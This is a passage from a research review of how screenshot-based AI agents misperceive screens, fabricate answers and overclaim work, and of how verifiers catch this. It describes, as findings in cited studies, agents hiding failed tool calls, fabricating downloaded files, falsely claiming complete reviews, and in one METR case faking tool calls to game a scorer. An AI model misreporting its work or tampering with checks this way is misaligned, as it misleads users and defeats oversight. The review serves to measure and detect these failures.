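On the action questions, the models recognised clicks well, with F1 scores from 0.85 to 0.96. They did worse on drags, where the best score was 0.76, and on key commands, where it was 0.66. The best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of cases. Key commands such as Ctrl+S can leave little trace on the screen, so this result fits the idea that small changes are hard to see. But a person can often get the same effect from a menu, so the models may also have had trouble inferring which keys caused it.

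An agent has an easier job in one respect, because it already knows which action it took. A model can also fail these questions and still complete tasks. Pillai and colleagues cite OSWorld scores of 80.4% for Holo 3.1, which came last on ordering, and 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came first.

### The same test on web pages

In *EvoGUI*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a similar test of 3,000 questions from recordings of people browsing the web, and tested 28 model configurations on it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, put three to five shuffled screenshots in the right order 58.3% of the time, compared with 8.0% for random guessing.

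In another test, the model sees a screen and picks which of two candidate screens came next. The best model chose correctly 83.6% of the time. Many models had more trouble when the wrong candidate was a later screen from the same task, which looked like progress but wasn't the result of the action just taken.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the screenshots with black images to see how much the model Qwen3.5-27B could guess. Its ordering score fell from 28.1% to 7.4%, which is about chance. Its score for naming the type of action fell less, from 57.5% to 43.1%. A model can thus give a plausible account of what happened on a screen without seeing it.

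The main results come from screenshots shrunk to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, which makes small text hard to read. Low resolution is only part of the problem, because larger images helped models name the action and its details but did not consistently help them pick the next screen.

### Finding the difference between two screenshots

Both benchmarks require models to see a change and interpret it. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models could see a change. It showed 13 models two nearly identical screenshots of a web page and asked them to list every difference.

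The researchers made each pair by changing one visual property of one element in the page's code, such as the colour of a button or the spacing of a line of text. They then redrew the page and checked that only pixels inside that element had changed. This produced 3,900 pairs with a known difference, divided equally among 13 types of change and three levels of difficulty. Another 500 pairs were identical, to test whether models would report a difference that wasn't there. A language model graded the answers. Three people reviewed a sample of 477 grades, and at least two of the three agreed with the grade in 97.1% of cases.

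The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Easy changes found | Hard changes found | All changes found | Identical pairs with an invented change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |

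Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score but missed about three in five real changes. GLM-4.6V-Flash missed more and also reported a change in almost a quarter of the identical pairs. Two other models reported almost nothing, so they found only about 5% of the real changes, though they never reported one that wasn't there.

How often models noticed a change depended much more on its type than on its size. Across the 13 types, the number of changed pixels had almost no correlation with how often models noticed the change (−0.08). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of changes that moved a whole row of items, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of changes to the wording, but no model found more than 26.7% of changes to the direction of a colour gradient.

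An agent rarely needs to notice a gradient or a slightly rounder corner, but it often needs to notice new text, which is among the easier changes to detect, so the results don't mean that agents overlook 60% of the effects of their actions. Some effects are as subtle as the changes in this test, though, such as a faint highlight on a selected cell or one changed digit in a price.

### Weak perception, expectation or missing information?

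A model may misread the screen for at least three reasons. It may miss a small change. It may expect its action to have worked and interpret the screen to match. Or the screenshot may not contain the information the model needs.

The *DiffSpot* results are the clearest evidence for weak perception. The model takes no action in that test, so its errors can't come from expecting an action to have succeeded. *DiffSpot* also checked that the pixels had changed, so the information was available to the model.

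Ma and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in complete agent runs. Their agent had a separate step, called a reflector, that compared the screenshots before and after each action and decided whether the action had worked. They examined 223 failed runs with the model GUI-Owl-32B and attributed 61 to wrong decisions by the reflector. The model misidentified what had changed on the screen in 43 of these cases, and in the other 18 it identified the changes correctly but misjudged whether they meant success.

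Almost all of these failures were in office software or in tasks that used several applications. Spreadsheets were the worst case, with reflector errors behind 23 of the 37 failed runs. The reflector sometimes mistook success for failure. In one run, the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript, and the reflector repeatedly judged that successful actions had failed because it missed a tiny change near the cursor.

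Even here, poor visual perception may not fully explain the errors. When Ma and colleagues drew red boxes around the changed areas, the agent's success rate rose only from 37.9% to 38.1%. When they instead made the model describe the changes before judging the action, the success rate rose to 42.1%. This suggests that the model could detect many of the changes but didn't check for them properly while also judging whether the action had worked.

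Expectation could be one reason models misread the screen. Ma and colleagues tested this by changing what they told the model when it described the changes on the screen. They normally told it only that the agent had clicked at certain coordinates, but in a second version they told it what the click was meant to do. Telling it the intention lowered the success rate by 1.38 percentage points, or about five of 361 tasks. The effect was small, but the model had been told the intention in both versions by the time it made its final judgment, so the test can't show how much expectation influences that judgment.

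Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied expectation more directly in *Don't Act Blindly*. They gave models an unchanged phone screen and a history stating that the agent had already carried out the action. To recover correctly, a model had to detect from the screen that the action had failed, rather than rely on the history and continue as if it had worked. GPT-5.1 chose a correct recovery in 21.9% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 37.0%.

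Much of the difficulty behind these scores may lie in choosing the correct next action at all, rather than in models believing the history. GPT-5.1 was right on only 23.1% of ordinary steps from the same collection of tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash on 42.2%. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action in just 11.0% of cases. Its other errors could include continuing as if the action had worked, but the scores don't show how often this happened.

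A training experiment in the same study gives better evidence. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only on examples in which every action succeeded raised its accuracy on ordinary steps from 31.2% to 42.6% but lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%. The expectation explanation predicts both changes. When failures made up 30% of the training examples, accuracy on ordinary steps was almost the same, at 41.7%, but the recovery rate rose to 45.5%. The experiment covered only one small model, and in every test case the failed action left the screen unchanged.

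Models given both text and an image can also favor the text over the image. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested cases in which the text description of a page contradicted its pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text in 11% of cases when it had to answer with a screen position and 98% when it had to answer with a text label. A screenshot-based agent normally gets no text description of the page, but it gets a written history of its own actions. It may likewise give that history too much weight, though this experiment didn't test that.

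Missing information is harder to study because researchers usually remove unclear cases from their benchmarks. Pillai and colleagues' reviewers discarded 1,182 of 2,732 candidate action questions (43%), largely because the two images did not identify a single action. That figure overstates the problem for an agent, which has a record of its own actions. A reviewer had confirmed that each remaining question had one defensible answer, so missing information can't explain most of the errors on those questions.

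Agents still encounter the unclear cases in live use. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a way of grading an agent's individual steps that labels a step "uncertain" when the evidence doesn't show whether the action took effect. Even a model that read every screenshot perfectly would need that label for a list that might be empty or might be loading. To find out, it would have to wait, take another screenshot or open the saved file. Developers do warn models against guessing, as in one prompt from *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) that tells the model never to assume that an action succeeded "without clear evidence in the screenshots".

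None of these experiments compares all three explanations on the same screens. A test could do this by showing a model identical images with different histories, then adding the next few frames of the recording. If the answer changed with the history, expectation would be responsible. If the extra frames corrected the answer, the first image had lacked information. Errors that remained after both changes would suggest weak perception or poor reasoning.

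### Have newer models improved?

The most recent models in these tests are those Pillai and colleagues used in July 2026. There appear to be no comparable results yet for models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Newer models complete more desktop tasks, but it isn't clear how much that tells us about their ability to recognise what changed between two screens. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher *EvoGUI* scores tended to do better on OSWorld, but they could compare only five models. Holo 3.1 is a counterexample, because it scored high on OSWorld but had the lowest ordering score in Desktop-Delta Bench. The *OS-Omni* tests included the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but they did not measure how well models recognise such changes.

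## Why do agents report answers they never saw?

In the fare example, the agent reported a cheapest fare of €149, which no screenshot showed. Such an answer could have several causes. The model may fill a gap with something plausible from its background knowledge, or misread one screen and build on the mistake. The harness may have deleted the screenshot that held the answer. Training may also have rewarded finished answers more than admissions of failure. These causes can combine. When a screenshot has been deleted, for example, training may influence whether the model fills the gap or reports that the information is missing.

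Much of the evidence comes from three studies, none of which used screenshots. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave models text descriptions of web pages and other software. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents broken file and download tools. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents review large folders of files. All three show what models do when they lack the evidence for an answer, but their percentages don't measure how often a screenshot-based agent makes up a price.

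### Filling a gap with a plausible answer

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models on 200 tasks. In the simplest type of task, the user attaches a file and asks a question about it, but every tool for reading the file returns an error. An honest agent would reply that the file wouldn't open. GPT-5 graded the replies, including its own, and an agent passed if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer came from.

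| What the agent faces | What counts as hiding the problem | GPT-5 | Range across 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file won't open | Answering without mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the answer | Answering without mentioning it | 75.0% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one will | Using the other file without saying so | 42.5% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.5% | 30.0–97.5% |
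| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 0% | 0–82.5% |

In the download tasks, some agents wrote a file themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus did this in 70% of the tasks where the file didn't exist. The researchers didn't count a file as fabricated if it contained any hint that it was synthetic.

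In some runs, the agent's own log recorded that it hadn't found the answer it went on to report. One agent looked for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and didn't find it, but still gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. A model has probably read about common drug doses many times in training, so it can produce a believable number without the file.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues found similar behaviour in the middle of tasks. They ran agents in six existing test environments and froze each run just before a point where a model was likely to go wrong. They gave the text of the run up to that point to a range of models and asked each for the next action. In one case, the agent had asked a simulated colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised it. Nothing in the agent's input answered that question. DeepSeek-chat replied that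 it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

On questions like this, between 32.3% and 49.6% of responses got the lowest score, which covers invented answers as well as ignoring the question or ending the task early. The range was 41.2% to 65.0% when the user asked for something impossible, such as filling in a field that the page didn't have. Models often assumed that a missing button existed and tried to click it. (These ranges leave out two DeepSeek models with incomplete results.)

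Both sets of rates are approximate because the grading model, o4-mini, agreed with human labels on only 75.6% of 160 sampled responses. The researchers also chose moments that tend to cause mistakes, so the rates don't apply to ordinary runs.

A model can also rely on background knowledge instead of evidence it has. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and didn't mention the change. Some of these approvals also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised the argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text.

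Models can also guess well about a screen they can't see, as Yang and colleagues' test with black images showed. But that test required an answer to every question, so it doesn't show that a model would choose to guess in a report.

Researchers could test this explanation on real screens by giving a page unusual values. For example, the page could list €611 as the cheapest fare on a route that normally costs about €150, but load too slowly for the agent to see the fare. If agents tended to report prices near €150, they would be relying on what such flights usually cost.

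### Carrying a misreading forward

An agent that misreads a screen usually still reports something that was on it. If it assumes the "Recommended" list is sorted by price, it will report the top fare as the cheapest. An agent that looks too early may report €189, the cheapest of the three fares that had loaded. Both answers are wrong, but the prices are real and appear in a screenshot, so neither mistake explains why an agent would report €149.

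A misread digit could explain a reported price that appears in no screenshot. If the list showed a fare of €199 in small print and the model read it as €149, the answer would count as a fabrication even though it came from misreading the screen.

An agent can also be wrong about what it did. In one case from Zhang, Sun and colleagues, an agent has to send different people messages about their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the click fails and Mike's chat stays open. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. If it then reported that it had contacted Mark, the report would follow from its earlier mistake, and the trajectory would show that the report was false.

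When the software didn't change as expected, the rate of such unfaithful actions ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models. The researchers kept only cases in which the input contained enough evidence for the right decision. The results therefore can't be due to missing information, but they don't show whether a model overlooked the evidence or gave more weight to what it expected.

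A misreading is harder to correct once the agent has written it in its notes. In later steps, the agent may rely on a note such as "sorted by price" without rechecking the screenshot, which may eventually no longer be available.

### When the harness deletes old screenshots

Anthropic's suggested defaults are to keep three screenshots and clear 25 at a time. With these settings, the harness removes nothing until it has more than 28 screenshots, then replaces 25 of them with a short placeholder noting that an image is missing. Clearing them in batches saves money because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged start of a prompt at a tenth of the normal price. Removing one screenshot per turn would keep changing the start, which would limit this reuse.

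A run as short as the fare example would lose no screenshots under these settings, so pruning couldn't explain its made-up price. Other harnesses, such as the one in the *OS-Omni* benchmark, drop screenshots after only a few steps.

Suppose an agent compares prices on 30 airline websites and sees a fare of €175 in its second screenshot. By the time it writes the report, that image is no longer in the model's input. If the model wrote "second airline, €175" when it saw the fare, it still has the price, because Anthropic's sample code removes images and leaves the text. If it wrote only "price found, moving on", it has to reopen the page, say that it no longer has the price, or guess.

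For runs of more than about 50 actions, Anthropic recommends also having a model summarise the conversation. The summary replaces everything in the history except a few recent screenshots. The sample prompt asks for eight sections, including the user's instructions, the actions taken and the progress so far. None is specifically for facts the agent has read on the screen, though developers can add such a section.

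Chen and Wang's fast controller saves time largely by not having the model describe each screenshot in words. But once the harness deletes a screenshot, such a description may be the model's only remaining record of it.

None of the three studies measured the effect of pruning. A researcher could test it directly by having the model write two final reports for each finished run, one with every screenshot and one with only the last three. Any difference in the number of unsupported claims would be due to the missing images.

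Pruning is unlikely to be the main cause of false reports in general, because agents also produce them when there is little to prune. The file-reading tasks in Guo and colleagues' study were short. Smyth and colleagues made sure each job's files would fit in the input of every proprietary model they tested, but most reports on unfinished work were still misleading.

### Reporting work that the agent didn't do

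Overclaiming means reporting more work or more certainty than the trajectory supports. A screenshot-based agent overclaims if it reports that it compared every fare when it saw only the top of the list.

Smyth and colleagues measured this with five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each job had between 100 and 519 files, and the agent had to write a one-page brief and report how it had scoped its review. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

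A program then searched the record of each run for text from every file. It counted a file as covered if the model had received even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each report with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it.

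The table shows six of the 12 models. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
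| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it makes the false claim or doesn't mention what the agent skipped. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports among the 12 models, at 59.0%, and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest, at 96.2%. This combined rate hides a difference in how the models misled. Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention what it had skipped, while Claude Opus 5 always did but often stated something untrue.

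Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so the innocent explanation that they lost track of a few files doesn't fit the results well. More capable models from the same company were also no more likely to disclose a gap.

The jobs were harder than many everyday tasks. The researchers made them large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Claude models look worse.

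### Does training reward a finished answer?

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to false reports. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever a grader scored well. A grader that sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent did the work it describes. If an agent scores lower for admitting a gap than for claiming the work is complete, training discourages the admission. Many training methods also give a whole run a single score, so they reinforce a false statement in an otherwise successful run along with everything else.

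Another possibility is that the training tasks were too easy. If a model always finished the work it reported, training would not distinguish doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only later, on jobs long enough that skipping files would save effort.

OpenAI has provided some evidence for the grader explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

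The results since then are mixed. GPT-5 always reported the problem when a file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues think this is probably due to OpenAI's training against deception. But GPT-5 hid the problem in 72.5% of tasks where the download tool was missing. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training may have taught the models to disclose some obstacles but not others. Neither study tested the same model with and without the training, so the size of its effect is unclear.

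The small experiment described in the previous section comes closest to a controlled one. In it, a model trained only on successful actions became worse at recovering from failed ones. But the experiment measured the model's next action, not what it would have told a user.

Guo and colleagues also blame weak error signals. A message such as "file not found" is a single line in a long input, usually without instructions on what to do next, and the model may treat it as a minor problem. Screenshot-based agents often get an even weaker signal, because a click that does nothing returns no error message.

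### Which instructions help?

Guo and colleagues changed the instructions and repeated some of their tests on three models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent hid the problem, before and after each change. The starting rates differ because the researchers applied the changes to different sets of tasks.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
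| Forbid guessing and require the agent to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |
| Drop the fixed answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Ask only for the download, with no second task | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Remove hints about what the file contains | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |

With the explicit rule, two of the three models left the problem unreported less than half as often, so the paper's abstract seems too pessimistic in calling the rule's effect limited. But an agent that still leaves between a quarter and a half of its failures unreported isn't reliable enough to use without checking.

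Developers use answer formats constantly, so their effect matters. A program that collects fares, for example, may require a reply containing only a number. If the format has no way to express "not found", a model that found no fare can report this only by breaking the format. Guo and colleagues removed the format altogether, but didn't test keeping it and adding a "not found" option, which would be easy to try.

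Removing the second task made agents report failed downloads more often, but it didn't make them fabricate fewer files. The fabrication rate stayed the same for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and rose by about five or six percentage points for the other two models.

Instructions can also reduce false reports indirectly, by getting the agent to do more of the work. In 600 runs, Smyth and colleagues told agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are additional agents that the main one directs. They banned this in another 600 runs. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

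The problem has persisted in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI has added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Guo and colleagues also found that a direct instruction helps, although both results come from work with files and tools.

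Other developers have reported related behaviour. In a passage quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the problems it found in coding work.

### How far do these results apply to screenshots?

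Screenshot-based agents write their reports much as the agents in these studies do, with a model producing text from whatever is in its input. They therefore probably also tend to fill gaps and leave out failures, though the rates may be quite different.

The closest match to a page that hasn't finished loading is Guo and colleagues' test with a file that opens normally but lacks the answer. In both cases, the agent gets no error message and has to notice for itself that the information is missing. Between 55% and 90% of replies in that test hid the problem, with an average of 76.4%, compared with 62.5% when the file wouldn't open at all. The file will never contain the answer, but a page may show it a second later, so a screenshot-based agent may be able to finish the task honestly by waiting.

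Screens can also contain clues that files don't. A spinner shows that something is missing, and an agent that recognises it may be less likely to guess. But images also give the model more to misread.

When Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed models pop-ups in a text description of the screen, the models gave unfaithful responses in at most 15% of cases, and several never did. Earlier studies that used images had found that pop-ups easily distracted agents, so tests on text may underestimate how often screenshot-based agents go wrong. The Zhang and Guo studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, so better evidence has to come from recent runs in real browsers, which the next section covers.

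### Error or deception?

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they found "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their boss. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Let g be the user's goal, τ the trajectory and R the final report. The function Φ equals 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Deception occurs when

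Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

This definition covers cases where the agent's report makes the task look successful but the trajectory shows that it failed. It would include an agent that misreads the screen, wrongly believes it has saved a file and says so.

Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition and ask only whether the agent did the work it reported. OpenAI uses the stronger word "deception". Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users".

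To count as deception in the everyday sense, the model would need to have registered that its claim was unsupported and made it anyway to create a false impression. The Xarelto run meets part of that standard, because the agent's log recorded that it had found no dose. But the run doesn't establish that the model intended to mislead. The model may have produced the kind of answer that usually follows such a question.

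An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask the model to report on the same finished trajectory with and without a warning that someone will compare the report with the screenshots. If the warning made false claims much rarer, simple misreading couldn't be the whole explanation. But the warning might also make the model look at the images more carefully, so the test would work best on claims where the model's earlier notes already recorded that the evidence was missing.

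The direction of the mistakes would also be informative, because honest errors should sometimes make an agent look worse than it was, as when the reflector in Ma and colleagues' study judged that successful edits had failed. Smyth and colleagues' results can't show whether agents' reports contain such errors, because the study put every run that covered all the files in one category, regardless of what the agent reported. Even if the errors strongly favoured the agent, the cause could be either a habit learned in training or an attempt to mislead.

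Error is a poor explanation for some false reports. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, so the case is weak evidence about why an agent would make up a fare.

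A false report misleads the user in either case, because it looks the same whatever caused it. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to see how much harm such reports could do. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete and couldn't rule out problems.

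## How are unsupported answers detected, and how common are they?

Finding out whether an agent saw what it reported requires comparing the report with the screenshots, because the report alone reveals little. In the fare example, €149 is a believable price for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo, and the agent's answer would read the same if it had seen that fare.

The last screenshot is weak evidence too. It shows a list of fares without €149, but the agent could have seen that price on an earlier screen. A final screen can also look right when the answer is wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 within certain limits. It set the correct filters and sorted the cars by price, so a human reviewer was inclined to trust the result. But the filtered list showed a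 cheaper car than the one the agent chose. In another run, the agent found the list of maps the user wanted but never included it in the answer.

People can check whole trajectories, but the work is slow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step of an agent's run, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. Most researchers therefore use a verifier, a program that judges from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded. The verifier is usually a model given detailed instructions.

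Older verifiers use only part of the record. The verifier for WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, gives a model the agent's answer and screenshots but not its actions. By default, it includes at most the last 30 screenshots. Another verifier, WebJudge, uses the actions and a selection of screenshots but leaves out the agent's final answer. This prevents a false answer from skewing the verdict, but it also means WebJudge can't detect false statements in the answer.

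### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues described in April 2026, uses the agent's actions, its answer and the relevant screenshots from the whole run. It works in eight steps:

1. **Write a rubric.** A model turns the task into a list of criteria, each worth some points, before it has seen anything of the run.
2. **Score without images.** A model scores each criterion from the agent's text and actions alone.
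3. **Select screenshots.** A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant few for each one.
4. **Extract evidence.** A model writes down what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. The program then corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be wrong.
5. **Score with images.** A model scores the criteria again. If the agent's text and a screenshot disagree, the screenshot takes precedence.
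6. **Look for side effects.** A model checks for lasting changes that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
7. **Judge the outcome.** A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
8. **Diagnose failures.** A model assigns each failure to a category and to a step in the run.

One run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls. Of those calls, 47 were for rating the screenshots, one per image, and these can all run at the same time.

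The order of the first two steps matters because, in early versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the run together, and the model tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Rubrics can also be too strict. For a task that involved finding a concert and some songs by its performers, an old rubric required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, though the user had asked for none of these. The agent failed with 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 under an improved rubric. Better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people.

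Scoring an agent's answers both with and without screenshots helps expose made-up claims. A scoring model that has the screenshots may use them to fill in support for something the agent stated without basis, so a difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. Scoring with screenshots can also catch very small errors. In one run, the agent lost a point for writing the name of a face wash as "Caron" when a screenshot showed "Cardon".

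Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion preserves evidence from the middle of a run. In the fare example, this method would probably select both the partial list from 1 second and the full list from 8 seconds for the criterion "report the cheapest fare", and neither list contains €149.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

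process score = points earned ÷ points available

The process score counts only the criteria that apply to a given run. One user asked how much it would cost to choose a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on two dates. The agent got 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so its process score was 10 out of 13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat-price criterion would not have applied and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

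The outcome score is a yes or no, depending on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that reaches a login page it can't get past and clearly reports this can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. If it made up a price instead, it would lose process points too.

An early mistake doesn't lower the score for every later step. In one task, the agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands, then report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. It lost points for that choice but earned the points for finding Timberlake's net worth. The outcome still counted as a failure because the final answer was wrong.

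### Five kinds of evidence

Rosset and colleagues sort an agent's claims into five categories according to what the screenshots show.

| Category | What the screenshots show | Example | Does it count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The claim is false | The agent reports that a business has no booking system, but a screenshot shows its booking calendar | Yes |
| Fabrication | Nothing that supports the claim | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot | Yes |
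| Omission | Only part of what the agent needed to check | The agent names the top hockey team in a conference after checking one of its two divisions | Yes |
| Supported inference from absence | No sign of something that isn't commonly known to exist | The agent finds no booking option on any page and reports that online booking isn't available | No |
| Visual confirmation | Support for something the agent left unstated | The user asks for female cardiologists, and photos confirm that the listed doctors fit | No |

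Contradictions can be hard to spot. One agent, asked to research an image-captioning model, opened the abstract of the model's paper, which gives an improvement of 2.8% on a measure of caption quality, but reported 6.2%. This is a contradiction rather than a fabrication because a screenshot shows the correct figure.

Fabrications can also deceive people. In another run, an agent listed the services available at several UPS locations, and an annotator gave it credit because they sounded like normal UPS services. After reading the verifier's reasons and rechecking the screenshots, the annotator found that no screenshot showed those services, and admitted to "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". As the previous section described, models may fabricate answers in much the same way.

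Inferring that something doesn't exist because the screenshots don't show it is reliable only if the page had finished loading. If an agent searches for flights between two capitals and mistakes a page that is still loading for an empty result, every screenshot will fit its report that there are no flights. The verifier might still reject the report as an omission, because such flights are commonly known to exist. Background knowledge would be little help in checking a less familiar fact, such as whether a small clinic takes online bookings.

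### How often does the verifier agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues compared three verifiers with human judgments on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and at least two outside annotators labelled each of the other 106.

The false positive rate in the table is the share of failed runs that a verifier marks as successes. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it marks as failures. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. All the figures are for outcomes.

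| Runs | Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| 140 | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| 140 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
| 106 | WebVoyager | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| 106 | WebJudge | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| 106 | Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones, so it is more useful for catching bad answers than for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

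Both sets of results probably overstate the Universal Verifier's accuracy. Its designer used the 140 runs to improve it over 32 rounds of changes, so they aren't an independent test. For the 106 runs, the table uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The labels they gave beforehand agreed with it much less, with a kappa of 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful. Its false positive rate against those earlier labels was 5%, so they also support the finding that it seldom passes a failed run.

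The paper concludes that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. On the 106 runs, this is true only for the later labels. Two annotators who hadn't seen the verifier's verdict agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57, well above the verifier's kappa of 0.39 with the earlier labels.

After seeing the verdict, annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly justified, as in the UPS case. Others may reflect a tendency to defer to a detailed explanation, and the study can't separate the two. The revised labels also put WebVoyager and WebJudge at a disadvantage, because annotators weren't shown the reasons behind those two systems' verdicts.

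Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design and not to the stronger model behind it. Their own results support this only in part. On the 140 runs, they tried both WebVoyager's method and their own with an older model, GPT-4o, and a newer one, GPT-5.2:

| Method | Model | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 0.43 |
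| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0.64 |

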